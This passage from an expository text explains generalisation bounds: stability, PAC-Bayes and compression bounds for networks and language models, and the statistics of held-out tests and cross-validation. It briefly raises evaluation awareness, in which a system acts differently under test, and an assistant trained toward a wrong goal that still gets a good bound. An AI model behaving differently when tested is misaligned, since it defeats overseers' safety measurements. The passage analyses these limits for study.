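Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy (2019), in *Sharper Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, shortened the proof and removed another logarithm from the bound. They also explain why the 2002 bound is looser. The generalisation gap is close to an average of n terms, one per training example, and stability makes these terms almost uncorrelated, so their errors largely cancel. The 2002 argument does not use this cancellation, and would give the same bound if all n terms were identical.

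In August 2026 a preprint by Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen (2026), *Logarithmic-Free Moment and Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, removed the remaining factor of log n. All of the bounds contain a term of order √(log(1/δ)/n), or its equivalent, for ordinary sampling error. They differ in the term that depends on γ:

| Result | Term in γ, up to constants | At γ = 1/√n and fixed δ |
|---|---|---|
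| Bousquet and Elisseeff, 2002 | γ·√(n·log(1/δ)) | constant |
| Feldman and Vondrak, 2018 | √(γ·log(1/δ)) | n^(−1/4) |
| Feldman and Vondrák, 2019 | γ·log n·log(n/δ) | n^(−1/2)·(log n)² |
| Bousquet and colleagues, 2019 | γ·log n·log(1/δ) | n^(−1/2)·log n |
| Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen, 2026 | γ·log(1/δ) | n^(−1/2) |

The newest bound still has large constants. Markov's inequality converts it into a 95% guarantee, but this guarantee is vacuous for the filter with 10,000 emails and falls below 1 at about 76,000.

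### How much further the bounds could fall

Liu and Lu (2020), in *A Tight Lower Bound for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, constructed a problem in which every input has a mirror image with the opposite answer. Their learner shifts its prediction slightly towards each training example. This lowers its loss on those examples but raises it equally on their mirror images, so training does not improve its population risk. For losses between 0 and 1, the gap between population and training risk is at least γ/4 + 1/(32√n) with probability at least 3/64. No general bound can therefore shrink faster than γ + 1/√n, but the result does not show how the gap must grow as δ falls.

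Dewasurendra's *The Sharp Tail of Uniform Stability*, another preprint from August 2026, addresses that question by constructing a single stable learner with a large gap. For every δ down to one exponentially small in n, with probability at least δ, the gap is at least a constant times (γ·log(1/δ) + √(log(1/δ)/n)) or a constant fraction of the largest possible loss, whichever is smaller. If both preprints' proofs hold up, the log n factor is unnecessary, the log(1/δ) factor is needed, and only the constants remain open. The lower bound doesn't rely on the proof of the upper bound, so an error in that proof wouldn't affect it.

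Dewasurendra's learner is artificial, and its number of features grows exponentially with n. Ordinary gradient descent may well do better on a particular problem, but a proof of that would have to use more than γ and the range of the loss.

### The same γ for true and random labels

The definition of uniform stability covers every pair of neighbouring samples, including samples with absurd labels. A training procedure therefore has one γ for a given sample size, whatever the labels. As Zhang and colleagues objected, that γ must be large enough to cover the generalisation gap in their random-label experiment, so it can't explain the much smaller gap with true labels.

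Fast training doesn't explain generalisation either. Hardt and colleagues claim that if stochastic gradient descent fits the data in a reasonable number of steps, the model is guaranteed to generalise. But when Zhang and colleagues trained networks on random labels, the networks fitted them, and training took only a small constant factor longer. For those networks, either at least one of the theorem's conditions fails or its constants make the bound vacuous.

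Bousquet and Elisseeff had already noted that uniform stability conflicts with a perfect fit, writing that a stable algorithm must accept a significant number of training errors. An algorithm that can fit any labels will also fit labels chosen by coin toss. Its training error on those labels is zero, so its generalisation gap equals its error on new data.

Stability can also be averaged over samples instead of measured in the worst case. *Hypothesis stability*, which Bousquet and Elisseeff also use, is the expected change in loss on a fresh example when one training example is removed. For example, a rule that copies the label of the most similar stored email fits every training label. It has no useful uniform stability, because replacing the nearest email can reverse the predicted label. But with n stored emails, a given one is nearest to a fresh email only about once in n times, so removing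 it rarely matters.

Their theorem then bounds the risk by the *leave-one-out error* plus a margin. The leave-one-out error is the average error on each email when the rule is applied without that email. For 10,000 emails and 95% confidence, the margin is about 10 percentage points. If the labels are assigned by coin toss, the leave-one-out error is about 50%, and the bound correctly gives no assurance. The empirical risk would be zero whether or not the labels were assigned this way.

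Average stability can also separate true labels from random ones directly, but in one version it does so almost by definition. Before the last step of the swapping argument, the expected gap exactly equals the average effect of replacing one example, so measuring that average is another way of measuring the gap. The average explains the gap only if one can show from other properties of the data and the training procedure that it should be small. Kuzborskij and Lampert attempted this for stochastic gradient descent in 2018, with data-dependent bounds that cover some non-convex losses. Feldman and Vondrak note that the kind of average stability they use does not yield high-probability bounds.

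### Privacy and information

*Differential privacy* formally limits what an algorithm's output can reveal about any one person's data. An algorithm is ε-differentially private if replacing one example changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε. For losses between 0 and 1, the expected loss on any email then changes by at most e^ε − 1, so privacy implies uniform stability with γ ≤ e^ε − 1. This bound is about 0.01 when ε = 0.01, but 1.7 when ε = 1, which is vacuous because the loss can't change by more than 1. The expectation is over the algorithm's own random choices, so the bound holds even for the 0-or-1 loss. A strongly private algorithm therefore cannot memorise random labels. But privacy, like uniform stability, is a worst-case condition, so it doesn't explain why a network that can memorise random labels does well when trained on true ones.

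A limit on the total information a model keeps about its sample is closer to what the experiment calls for. *Mutual information*, I, measures how much knowing the trained model reduces uncertainty about the training data. Xu and Raginsky proved in 2017 that, for losses between 0 and 1, the expected gap is at most

√( I / (2n) ),

with I in natural units, of which one bit is about 0.69. A filter written in 1,000 bits can keep at most 1,000 bits about its sample, so with 10,000 emails its expected gap is at most 19 points, the same as the finite-class margin. A much longer filter has the same guarantee if only 1,000 bits' worth of it depends on the emails.

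Unlike γ, mutual information depends on the data distribution and therefore on the labels. A network that memorises random labels from ten classes must store at least ln 10 ≈ 2.3 nats per image, so the bound is at least 1.07 at any sample size, which makes it vacuous. A network trained on true labels might store far less, but this is difficult to establish because mutual information is hard to estimate for a large network and can be infinite when the weights are continuous and training involves no randomness.

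### The loss in the definition

The value of γ depends on the loss. The penalised filter has γ = 0.01 under the capped hinge loss. Under a graded loss that is 100 times as steep because it assigns a higher loss to lost mail, the same distance between the two sets of weights implies only that γ ≤ 1. The guarantee can then be too loose to be useful, as with Hoeffding's margin.

The swapping argument also requires the training emails and the fresh one to come from the same distribution. If z′ comes from next year's mail, swapping it with zᵢ changes the expectations, so the proof fails.

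A perfectly stable algorithm can still return an assistant with the wrong goal. An algorithm that ignores its data and always returns the assistant that blocks strangers has γ = 0 for every loss, and its expected generalisation gap is zero on every distribution. The assistant loses job offers from strangers at the same expected rate in the training sample and in new mail.

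## Bounds calculated for trained networks

Bounds based on hypothesis classes or uniform stability are usually vacuous for large networks trained in the ordinary way. Since 2017, however, researchers have calculated informative bounds for particular trained networks. Most of this work uses *PAC-Bayes* theory, which gives each model its own margin, so the margin can be small for the model that training finds even if the class also contains networks that memorise random labels.

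### A prior and a posterior

PAC-Bayes theory uses two probability distributions over models. The analyst fixes the *prior*, P, before seeing the data and chooses the *posterior*, Q, afterwards. To classify an email, the system draws a filter at random from Q and applies it. The names come from Bayesian statistics, but the prior doesn't have to reflect anyone's beliefs. The theorem holds for any prior, and a badly chosen one only makes the bound looser.

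The margin depends on the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, KL(Q‖P), which measures how much Q differs from P. It is the average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) over models h drawn from Q. It is zero if the two distributions are the same, and it grows as Q concentrates on models that were improbable under P.

David McAllester published the first theorems of this kind in 1998. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, give a later standard form. For losses between 0 and 1 and n i.i.d. examples, with probability at least 1 − δ, every posterior Q satisfies

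average population risk under Q ≤ average empirical risk under Q + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n) ).

For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the margin is 2.0 percentage points if Q equals the prior. If Q is instead the prior restricted to a region of well-performing filters that held one millionth of the prior's probability, the divergence is ln(1,000,000) ≈ 13.8, and the margin rises to only 3.3 points.

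### Paying by the bit

If Q puts all its weight on a single model h, the divergence is ln(1/P(h)). A bound for this case needs only Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound. Instead of dividing the failure probability δ equally among the models, give each model h the share δ·P(h). For one fixed model, the population risk exceeds the empirical risk by more than t with probability at most exp(−2nt²). Setting this equal to δ·P(h) gives the margin

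t = √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ).

The shares add up to at most δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ, every model is within its own margin.

This becomes a *compression bound* when the prior is based on a fixed code that describes each model as a string of bits, where no string is the beginning of another. A model with a description of C bits can then have prior probability 2^(−C), because these probabilities add up to at most 1. ln(1/P(h)) is then C·ln 2, or about 0.69 per bit. With 10,000 emails and δ = 0.05, a 1,000-bit filter has a margin of 19 points, as in the finite-class bound. But a 100-bit filter has a margin of 6 points, even if the class also contains filters a billion bits long.

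A compression bound, like the mutual-information bound, can distinguish a network trained on true labels from one trained on random labels, because a network that memorises random labels needs a long description.

As with finite classes, the margin is small only because few models can have short descriptions in a code fixed in advance, so this result is not the missing theorem that links the simplicity of a single model to good generalisation.

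### The first informative bound for a modern network

In *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, Dziugaite and Roy (2017) computed generalization bounds for networks trained on a two-class version of MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The networks had up to millions of weights but were trained on only tens of thousands of examples. John Langford and Rich Caruana had used the same approach in 2001 on networks with two hidden units.

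Dziugaite and Roy suspected that gradient descent finds good weights only where a large surrounding region of weights is nearly as good. If so, a posterior can spread over that region, which keeps its divergence from the prior fairly small. They started from the trained weights and used gradient descent again to find the normally distributed posterior with the lowest bound. The prior was also a normal distribution, and they picked its width from a list fixed in advance, which loosened the bound slightly.

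They used a version of the theorem that is tighter when the training error is low. If the training error is zero and the complexity term, (KL + ln(n/δ))/(n − 1), is 0.1, this version limits the population risk to 9.5%, while a square-root bound gives 22%. Their final bounds on the error were between 16% and 22%. Held-out data gave bounds of around 3% for the same problem.

The 16–22% bounds apply to a *stochastic* network, which draws new weights from Q for every prediction. Dziugaite and Roy state that they have not bounded the error of the original network with its weights fixed.

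### Language models

A language model predicts the next *token*, a word or part of a word, from the preceding text. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) overcame three obstacles to a compression bound for these models: the tokens in a text depend on one another, the usual loss has no upper limit, and the models have far more weights than an image classifier.

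Lotfi and colleagues treated each document, rather than each token, as one example. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. This loss has no upper limit, because the probability can be arbitrarily close to zero. They therefore mixed the model's predictions with a uniform distribution over the vocabulary, giving the uniform part a small weight α. With a vocabulary of V tokens, every token then has a probability of at least α/V, so the loss is at most log₂(V/α) bits.

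SubLoRA shortens a model's description by starting from random weights that a short program can regenerate and training only a small set of numbers that determine all the changes to those weights. It gave informative bounds for models with over 800 million weights, trained on a dataset of more than 9 billion tokens, and the bounds were better for larger models.

"Non-vacuous" here means better than uniform guessing. With a vocabulary of 50,000, guessing picks the wrong token 99.998% of the time, so a bound can be non-vacuous and still allow a very poor model. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) remark in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale* that the compression has to shrink the model more than a hundredfold, which severely degrades its performance.

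### Counting tokens that depend on each other

A training set contains far more tokens than documents, so a bound that counts tokens allows a much longer description of the model. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) counted tokens instead of documents, and Finzi and colleagues tightened the result.

Tokens are not independent, but the differences between their actual and expected losses still tend to cancel, much as independent errors do. Given the preceding text, the next token has some probability distribution, and the model has an expected loss under it. The actual loss minus this expected loss averages zero, whatever the preceding text. The running total of these differences is called a *martingale*. *Azuma's inequality* extends Hoeffding's to martingales, and the 2024 bound uses it. *Freedman's inequality* also takes the variance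 into account, and it gives a tighter limit if the losses vary little. Its usual form needs the true variance, which is unknown, so Finzi and colleagues proved a version that they could calculate from the training text and the model's own predictions.

Let c be the length of the model's description in *nats* (units of about 1.44 bits) divided by the number of training tokens, with a negligible addition for δ. Their bound is

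population loss ≤ training loss + c·ln V + Σ√c + √(2c) + loss from rounding the weights,

where Σ measures how much the losses vary and the term √(2c) covers the mixing with uniform guesses. The bound concerns *compute-optimal* models, which get the most out of a given computing budget. Such models have about 20 training tokens per weight at any size. At 3 bits per weight, c is therefore about 1/9. With V = 50,000, Finzi and colleagues estimate that the four added terms come to about 1.8 nats per token, of which c·ln V accounts for 1.2. An Azuma-type term would be about 2.6 on the same figures.

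A bound of 3.8 nats is informative because uniform guessing has a loss of about 11, but it is loose compared with the training loss of around 2. A loss of 2 nats corresponds to choosing among about 7 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 3.8 to choosing among about 45.

Finzi and colleagues evaluated the bound on Pythia, a family of openly released models with 70 million to 12 billion weights, but left out the largest because it performed badly after its weights were rounded to 4 bits each. The bound improved with model size, mainly because the training loss did. The two largest terms added to the training loss didn't shrink. The claim that the generalisation gap shrinks depends on a second argument, that the information a model takes from its data grows more slowly than the data. Finzi and colleagues estimated this information from how the loss fell during training. At Pythia's sizes, the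 estimate gave worse bounds than counting the bits used to store the model, but they expect it to give better ones at around 20 to 30 billion weights if the observed trend in training losses continues.

The population loss in this theorem also has a narrower meaning than usual. It is an average over the contexts in the training data, with only the next token drawn afresh. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that the relationship between this loss and the loss on whole new texts is not fully understood.

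### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

Developers now often train language models on tasks that a program can check, such as maths problems with known answers. The model writes several answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, July 2026) gives the first informative bounds for this kind of training on models with billions of weights.

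A language model draws its tokens at random, so the same model can pass or fail the same task. Zhu and colleagues rewrote this process as a fixed rule with random noise as an input: add noise to each token's score and pick the token with the highest total. With a suitable noise distribution, this gives exactly the original probabilities. The noise doesn't depend on the model, so it can be treated like any other part of the sample. For n training tasks, k answers per task and scores between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ, every model in the class satisfies

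expected score ≥ measured score − (1 + 1/√k) · √( (C·ln 2 + 2·ln C + ln(2/δ)) / (2n) ).

C is the number of bits needed to describe how training changed the model. The original model adds nothing to C because it was fixed beforehand. The term 2·ln C accounts for marking where the description ends.

The formula shows how small the change must be. With k = 64 and δ = 0.05, a penalty of five percentage points requires

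C·ln 2 + 2·ln C + ln 40 = 2n·(0.05/1.125)² ≈ 0.00395·n.

For 438,908 tasks, the right-hand side is about 1,734, which allows about 2,470 bits, or 309 bytes. For 2,544,390 tasks, it allows about 14,470 bits. Both limits are roughly one bit for every 177 tasks.

Zhu and colleagues got close to this with Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with 4 billion weights. They first trained a *teacher* with an ordinary *adapter*, a set of added weights that modifies a frozen model. They then trained a *student* to imitate the teacher's token probabilities on the student's own answers. The student's adapter had only 3,984 adjustable numbers, each rounded to one of five values. Without the teacher, the bounds were 15% lower on average. The table applies the formula to each domain:

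| Domain | Training tasks | Bits allowed by a five-point penalty | Bits in the student's adapter | Penalty for those bits (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 2,570 | 7,726 | 8.6 |
| Programming | 504,885 | 2,850 | 3,426 | 5.5 |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 2,470 | 3,710 | 6.1 |
| Database queries | 2,544,390 | 14,470 | 7,987 | 3.7 |

To save computation, they measured each student's score on 4,096 randomly chosen tasks, which adds 2.2 points to each penalty. The totals agree with the published results, in which the bounds at δ = 0.05 are 6 to 11 points below the student's measured accuracy. The bounds are also 9 to 51 points above the original model's accuracy, which is a much more demanding comparison than random guessing. Some of this improvement may be in formatting, because the original model scored only about 4% on database queries, where the checker required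 a strict output format.

Zhu and colleagues point out that the score in the bound need not be the one used in training. On database queries, the teacher's reward was 1 for a correct result, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for a malformed answer, but the bound is on accuracy. The proof allows this because it depends only on the length of the adapter's description and its measured score, not on how the adapter was trained. The same theorem could therefore bound the rate of an unwanted behaviour, if a program could detect that behaviour in each answer. The bound covers only what the program checks, so a query that returns the right result for the wrong reason counts as correct in both the measurement and the bound.

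The guarantee holds only if the tasks the model is used on come from the same distribution as the training tasks. Zhu and colleagues also exclude environments that change over time, such as live online tools. Their second theorem covers a different distribution but needs a labelled sample from it. If nobody used that sample to choose the model, the terms in C disappear and the bound is essentially Hoeffding's for a model fixed in advance.

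### Compared with a held-out test

That second theorem also applies to fresh tasks from the original distribution. With 4,096 held-out tasks and 64 answers to each, its margin is 2.4 points at δ = 0.05, however long the model's description is. It would also cover the teacher. The compression bound doesn't, and the students kept only 84–97% of their teachers' accuracy.

Each training run in this experiment lasted 200 steps with 64 tasks per step, so it used at most 12,800 tasks. Even six such runs, enough to try three learning rates for both teacher and student, would leave over 80% of the smallest dataset unused. A developer who wanted only a reliable accuracy figure could have set some of those tasks aside for testing and skipped the compression.

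A bound calculated from training data should be more useful when data is scarce, because it doesn't require setting any aside for testing. In *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025) calculated such bounds for prompts, the written instructions given to a language model. They used a language model's own probabilities as the prior, so a natural-sounding prompt has a small penalty. On a hate-speech dataset, the prompt "Is this hate speech?" had a training error of 13.1% on up to 160 examples and a test error of 11.2%. The bound on its error was 46.8% at 90% confidence. A long, detailed prompt chosen for accuracy alone had a vacuous bound of 163%. Holding out 80 of the 160 examples for testing would have given a one-sided Hoeffding margin of only 12 points.

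The practical advantage of a compression bound over a held-out test is that it stays valid however many adapters someone tries on the same data, because it covers every model at once. A held-out test assumes that its examples played no part in the choice of adapter.

The other reason to calculate these bounds is to explain why networks generalise, which was Dziugaite and Roy's stated aim. A good test score shows that a network does well on new data, but not why. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, make this case for a bound based on how many features a language model's internal activity uses. They concede that a plain Hoeffding bound on the same frozen model would be tighter, but object that it would give no insight into the model's structure. However, their bound also uses held-out data, and the tighter bound holds whether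 or not the model uses few features, so their bound can't show that the model does well because it uses few features. Dziugaite and Roy's result is better evidence for an explanation because they derive a limit on the error from the training data and a measured property of the weights.

### Whether the bound covers the deployed model

The compression and PAC-Bayes bounds all apply to a modified model: a network with random weights, a heavily compressed or rounded one, or a student that imitates the original network. None of them implies anything about the original without a further step that limits how much the two models differ.

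Bazinet and colleagues supply such a step. Whenever the original model makes an error, either the surrogate makes one too or the two models disagree. Therefore

risk of the original ≤ risk of the surrogate + probability that they disagree.

Estimating the disagreement requires fresh inputs but no labels, so the data are much cheaper to collect. On CIFAR-10, the original network had a test error of 5.8%. Its compressed surrogate had an error bound of 20.2%, and adding the disagreement between the two gave a bound of 35.1% for the original. With labels for the roughly 9,000 images used to measure disagreement, Hoeffding's inequality would have given the original a bound of about 7.5% at the same 99% confidence.

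Their tightest bound for the original network was 17.4%. They obtained it by training the surrogate on a random part of the data and testing it on the rest, so it is really a held-out test of the surrogate. The method was less successful with GPT-2, an early language model, which they had trained to classify product reviews. The bound on its loss was 0.152, out of a maximum possible 0.18, while its test loss was 0.010.

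The same inequality can bound the difference in error between two versions of a model, even if neither version has a useful bound of its own. Developers often round a model's weights to make it cheaper to run, so the version they deploy may differ from the one they tested. For some 4-bit versions of their review classifiers, Bazinet and colleagues bounded the resulting change in error at about two percentage points.

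A small disagreement is weak evidence about goals, because it is an average over inputs from D. If wanted emails from strangers are rare enough under D, the assistant that blocks strangers almost never disagrees with one that has the intended goal. If both rules fit the training data equally well, a compression bound may even give the wrong assistant the better guarantee, because "block strangers" probably has a shorter description than any rule for what a particular user wants to read.

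## Held-out tests, cross-validation and dependent data

If nobody used the test examples to train or choose a model, the model counts as fixed with respect to them, so Hoeffding's bound for a single filter applies to a network of any size. The analyst doesn't need a hypothesis class, a stability constant or a short description of the weights. But the test examples must be independent of each other and of the model, and real tests often fail one or both conditions.

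### Exact intervals and the rule of three

Hoeffding's inequality holds for every loss between 0 and 1, so it allows for the largest possible variance, ¼, which occurs when half of the answers are wrong. This makes it loose when errors are rare, since at an error rate of 3% the variance is only about 0.03. With the 0-or-1 loss, the number of errors in n independent trials follows the binomial distribution, which gives a sharper interval. The *Clopper–Pearson interval*, which dates from 1934, excludes an error rate if a count at least as high as the observed one, or at least as low, would have a probability below 2.5% under that rate. For 300 errors in 10,000 emails, it runs from about 2.7% to 3.4%, while Hoeffding's interval runs from 1.6% to 4.4%.

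A common shortcut is the normal approximation, which takes the average score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends it for language-model tests with many questions. It can fail badly on small tests, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against it for fewer than a few hundred questions. One of that paper's examples is a tool-use benchmark with 20 tasks. If a model completed all 20, the estimated standard error would be zero and the approximation would give an interval of zero width at 100%, whereas the exact interval extends down to 83%.

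Safety testers often face the case of no failures at all. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, we can exclude every p for which this is below 0.05, which leaves

p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

This is the *rule of three*. It is also the earlier bound for filters that make no mistakes, with a class of one filter.

After 10,000 clean trials, the failure rate could be as high as 0.03%. If people use the system a million times a day, that rate would mean up to about 300 failures a day. Hoeffding's inequality gives a looser limit of about 12,000. Testers would need about three million clean trials to lower the limit to one failure a day. A single failure among the 10,000 trials would raise the limit from 300 to about 470 failures a day.

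The figure of 300 is an upper limit, and the true rate may be zero. The limit holds only if the daily uses come from the same distribution as the trials, the system behaves the same way in both, and the testers can recognise a failure. Evaluation awareness would violate the second condition.

### Cross-validation

When examples are scarce, setting some aside for testing leaves even fewer for training. *K-fold cross-validation* splits the n examples into K equal folds and trains K models, each on all folds but one. Each model then classifies the fold it was not trained on. With 100 emails and ten folds, ten filters each train on 90 emails and classify the other 10, and the estimate is the average of the 100 losses. *Leave-one-out* cross-validation, which gives the leave-one-out error in the stability bounds, is the case K = n.

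The uncertainty of this average is hard to estimate because the losses are not independent. Emails in the same fold share a model, and the models for different folds share most of their training data. Each email is also test data for one model and training data for the others. Bengio and Grandvalet (2004) proved in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation* that no formula based on the losses from one run of cross-validation gives the right variance on average for every distribution.

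Let σ² be the variance of a single loss, ω the covariance of two losses in the same fold and γ the covariance of two losses in different folds. With m = n/K examples per fold, the variance of the average is

(σ² + (m − 1)ω + (n − m)γ) / n.

We can try to estimate this variance by multiplying pairs of observed losses. The expected product of two losses is their covariance plus μ², where μ is the mean loss. To get the right multiples of σ², ω and γ, the three kinds of product must have total weights of 1/n, (m − 1)/n and (n − m)/n. These weights add up to 1, so the expected value of the estimate is too large by μ². Removing the μ² would require weights that add up to zero. Bengio and Grandvalet separately rule out estimates of other forms and point out that repeating cross-validation with different splits of the same data doesn't help. A plain held-out test of one trained model avoids this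 problem because its losses are independent once the model is fixed.

The theorem doesn't imply that every estimate is badly biased on every problem. In simulations with linear regression on 30 features, covariance between folds mattered mainly in small samples. But when the data contained outliers, this covariance contributed about as much to the total variance as σ² did, even with 20 examples per feature.

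Cross-validation also estimates a different quantity from the one a developer usually wants, which is the risk of the model trained on the data at hand. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021) show in *Cross-validation* that for ordinary linear regression the method estimates the average risk of models trained on many samples of the same kind. They prove that, if the noise is normally distributed and the inputs are held fixed, the cross-validation estimate is statistically independent of the fitted model's risk. This is because the risk depends only on the fitted coefficients, the estimate depends only on the residuals (the differences between the observed and fitted values), and the coefficients and residuals are independent in this setting. Cross-validation on a second dataset with the same inputs and fresh labels would therefore be just as informative about the first model's risk.

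This is a limited problem because a model's own risk is usually close to the average. The difference becomes negligible if the number of features stays fixed while the sample grows. The proof covers only linear regression, but earlier researchers had also observed that cross-validation only weakly tracks the particular model's risk.

A more practical problem is that cross-validation's error bars can be too narrow. Bates and colleagues simulated 90 examples with 1,000 features, of which only four affected the label. Intervals that should have missed the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time, and would have needed to be about 1.6 times as wide. They propose *nested cross-validation*, which sets one fold aside, runs cross-validation on the rest and compares the result with the error on the held-out fold. Repeating this over many random splits shows how far off cross-validation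 tends to be. The resulting intervals had roughly the intended coverage in many of the simulations, but the method requires many more training runs.

### Groups of related examples

Training a large language model ten times just to test it is rarely practical, so developers usually test a single trained model on a fixed set of questions. Many of these questions come in groups, such as several about one text, and a model that misreads the text may get the whole group wrong.

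Suppose the n questions come in groups of m, and two scores in the same group have correlation ρ. If the groups are independent, the variance of the average score is the usual variance multiplied by the *design effect*,

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Dividing n by the design effect gives the effective number of questions. For 1,000 questions in 100 groups of 10 with ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the test is only as precise as one with about 180 independent questions. If the model scores 80%, the 95% margin is 5.8 points, whereas the usual formula gives 2.5.

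Writing more questions about the same texts barely helps. With 100 questions per text, the test has 10,000 questions, but the effective number rises only from 182 to 198. It cannot exceed 200, the number of texts divided by ρ. Collecting ten times as many texts, with ten questions each, would raise it to about 1,800.

In practice, groups differ in size and ρ is unknown. Miller recommends *clustered standard errors*, which estimate the covariance within groups directly from the scores. Miller calculated them for Anthropic's models on two reading tests, DROP and RACE-H, and on MGSM, which consists of 250 maths problems in ten languages each. The last column divides the number of questions by the square of the ratio:

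| Test | Questions | Groups | Clustered ÷ usual standard error | Effective questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | about 710 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | about 2,890 |

RACE-H has about a third as many questions as DROP but almost three times the effective sample size. These corrections are easy to calculate, but *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for them, reports that researchers still mostly publish scores without error bars.

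Repeated answers to the same question also form a group. Suppose the probability that a model answers a question correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. Two answers to the same question then have a correlation of 1/3. With 1,000 questions and ten answers to each, the design effect is 4, so the 10,000 answers estimate the model's accuracy as precisely as 2,500 independent answers would. More answers per question reduce the randomness from how the model responds, but not from which questions are in the test.

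Correlation between two models' scores can also make a comparison more precise. If the models answer the same questions, and their scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the difference between their scores is half what it would be on separate sets of questions. Miller therefore advises analysing the difference question by question.

Near-duplicates also bias the test score when they fall on both sides of the split. Randomly halving the earlier sample of 100 messages with 100 copies of each puts copies of practically every message in both halves, so even the filter that only recognises stored spam makes no mistakes on the test half. Wider error bars don't correct this bias. Keeping all copies of a message on the same side of the split reveals that the filter fails to recognise new spam.

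The random split is the right one if future mail will consist of the same 100 messages. A split by group measures how well the model does on new groups, and the groups have to match the intended use. Hardt and Recht trace what may be the first train-test split to Woody Bledsoe, who worked on handwritten characters from 50 people. He trained his system on 40 writers and tested it on the other 10, so his error rate of about 60% was for people whose handwriting the system had not seen. But with only ten test writers, such a result has a wide margin of error no matter how many characters each person wrote.

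### Time order, mixing and exchangeability

Shuffling a year of email before splitting it lets a spam filter train on December's messages and then classify November's, which it could never do in use. Splitting by time avoids this. Training a filter on mail up to the end of June and testing it on July's shows how well such a filter does one month ahead, including the effect of any changes that month. Because this covers only one month, analysts often repeat the test with later cut-off dates.

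Losses on neighbouring days also tend to be correlated. If the correlation between daily error rates h days apart is r^h, then n days estimate the average error rate about as precisely as n(1 − r)/(1 + r) independent days would. For example, 1,000 days with r = 0.9 are equivalent to about 53 independent days.

Theorems for such data often assume *mixing*, which means that events far apart in time are almost independent. One measure of the dependence is the coefficient β(a), the most that any probability can change if we replace everything at least a steps in the future with an independent copy. In a mixing sequence, β(a) falls to zero as a grows.

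The standard proof splits the data into consecutive blocks and uses every other one. Splitting 10,000 emails into 200 blocks of 50 leaves 100 blocks separated by gaps of 50 emails. Treating these blocks as independent changes any probability by at most 99·β(50). Hoeffding's inequality then applies to the 100 block averages and gives a margin of 13.6 points, ten times the i.i.d. margin, with a failure probability of at most 5% plus 99·β(50). The emails within a block can depend on each other in any way.

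This argument also requires the sequence to be *stationary*, meaning that its probabilities don't change over time. A permanent change in spammers' methods violates that. The value of β(50) is also usually unknown. The martingale inequalities in the bounds for language models require neither stationarity nor a value for β(50), but they apply to the average over contexts that occurred in the training text.

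*Exchangeability*, the assumption that every order of the examples is equally probable, is weaker than i.i.d. Emails drawn at random from an archive without replacement are exchangeable but not independent, because each draw changes what is left. Hoeffding's 1963 paper proves that his bound also holds for sampling without replacement. A random sample of 10,000 emails from an archive of a million therefore gives the average loss over the whole archive to within 1.4 points, even if the archive is full of duplicates and its contents changed over the years. The random draw makes the sample exchangeable whatever process produced the archive, but the conclusion applies only to that archive.

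Applying the test result to the next email requires that email to be exchangeable with the test emails. If it is, the probability of 10,000 clean trials followed by a failure is at most 1 in 10,001, because a lone failure among the 10,001 emails is equally likely to be in any position. The probability of a failure once the test is known to be clean can be higher than this if clean tests are rare. Gradual change breaks exchangeability because it makes the order of the emails informative.

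### Choosing models by their test scores

Now suppose the test emails are i.i.d., but developers use them to compare k models. If all k models existed before anyone saw a test score, the finite-class bound covers them, and its margin grows only as √(log k / n). The margin was 2.3 percentage points for about 1,000 filters and 10,000 emails.

Developers rarely fix all their models in advance. They look at a score, change the model and test again, so later models depend on the test set. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, show how much damage this can do with an attack on the leaderboard of a machine-learning competition:

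1. Submit k lists of random yes-or-no labels for the test examples.
2. Keep the lists whose reported accuracy is above 50%.
3. Submit the majority vote of those lists.

With 10,000 test examples, the lists the attacker keeps match the true labels about 0.4 percentage points more often than chance. The majority vote combines these small advantages, and for k = 1,000 it matches about 57% of the test labels, though the attacker has learned nothing that would help with new examples. In general, the false improvement is of order √(k/n). One round of adaptation is enough to produce it, since only the final submission depends on earlier scores.

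Hardt and Recht bound the error that adaptive reuse of a test set can introduce. On n test examples, the number of errors can take only n + 1 values, so someone who makes k choices of model, each by a fixed rule from the previous scores, can reach at most about (n + 1)^k models. A union bound over all of them gives a margin of order √(k·log(n + 1)/n). With 1,000 adaptive choices and 10,000 examples, the margin is about 68 percentage points, which is close to useless.

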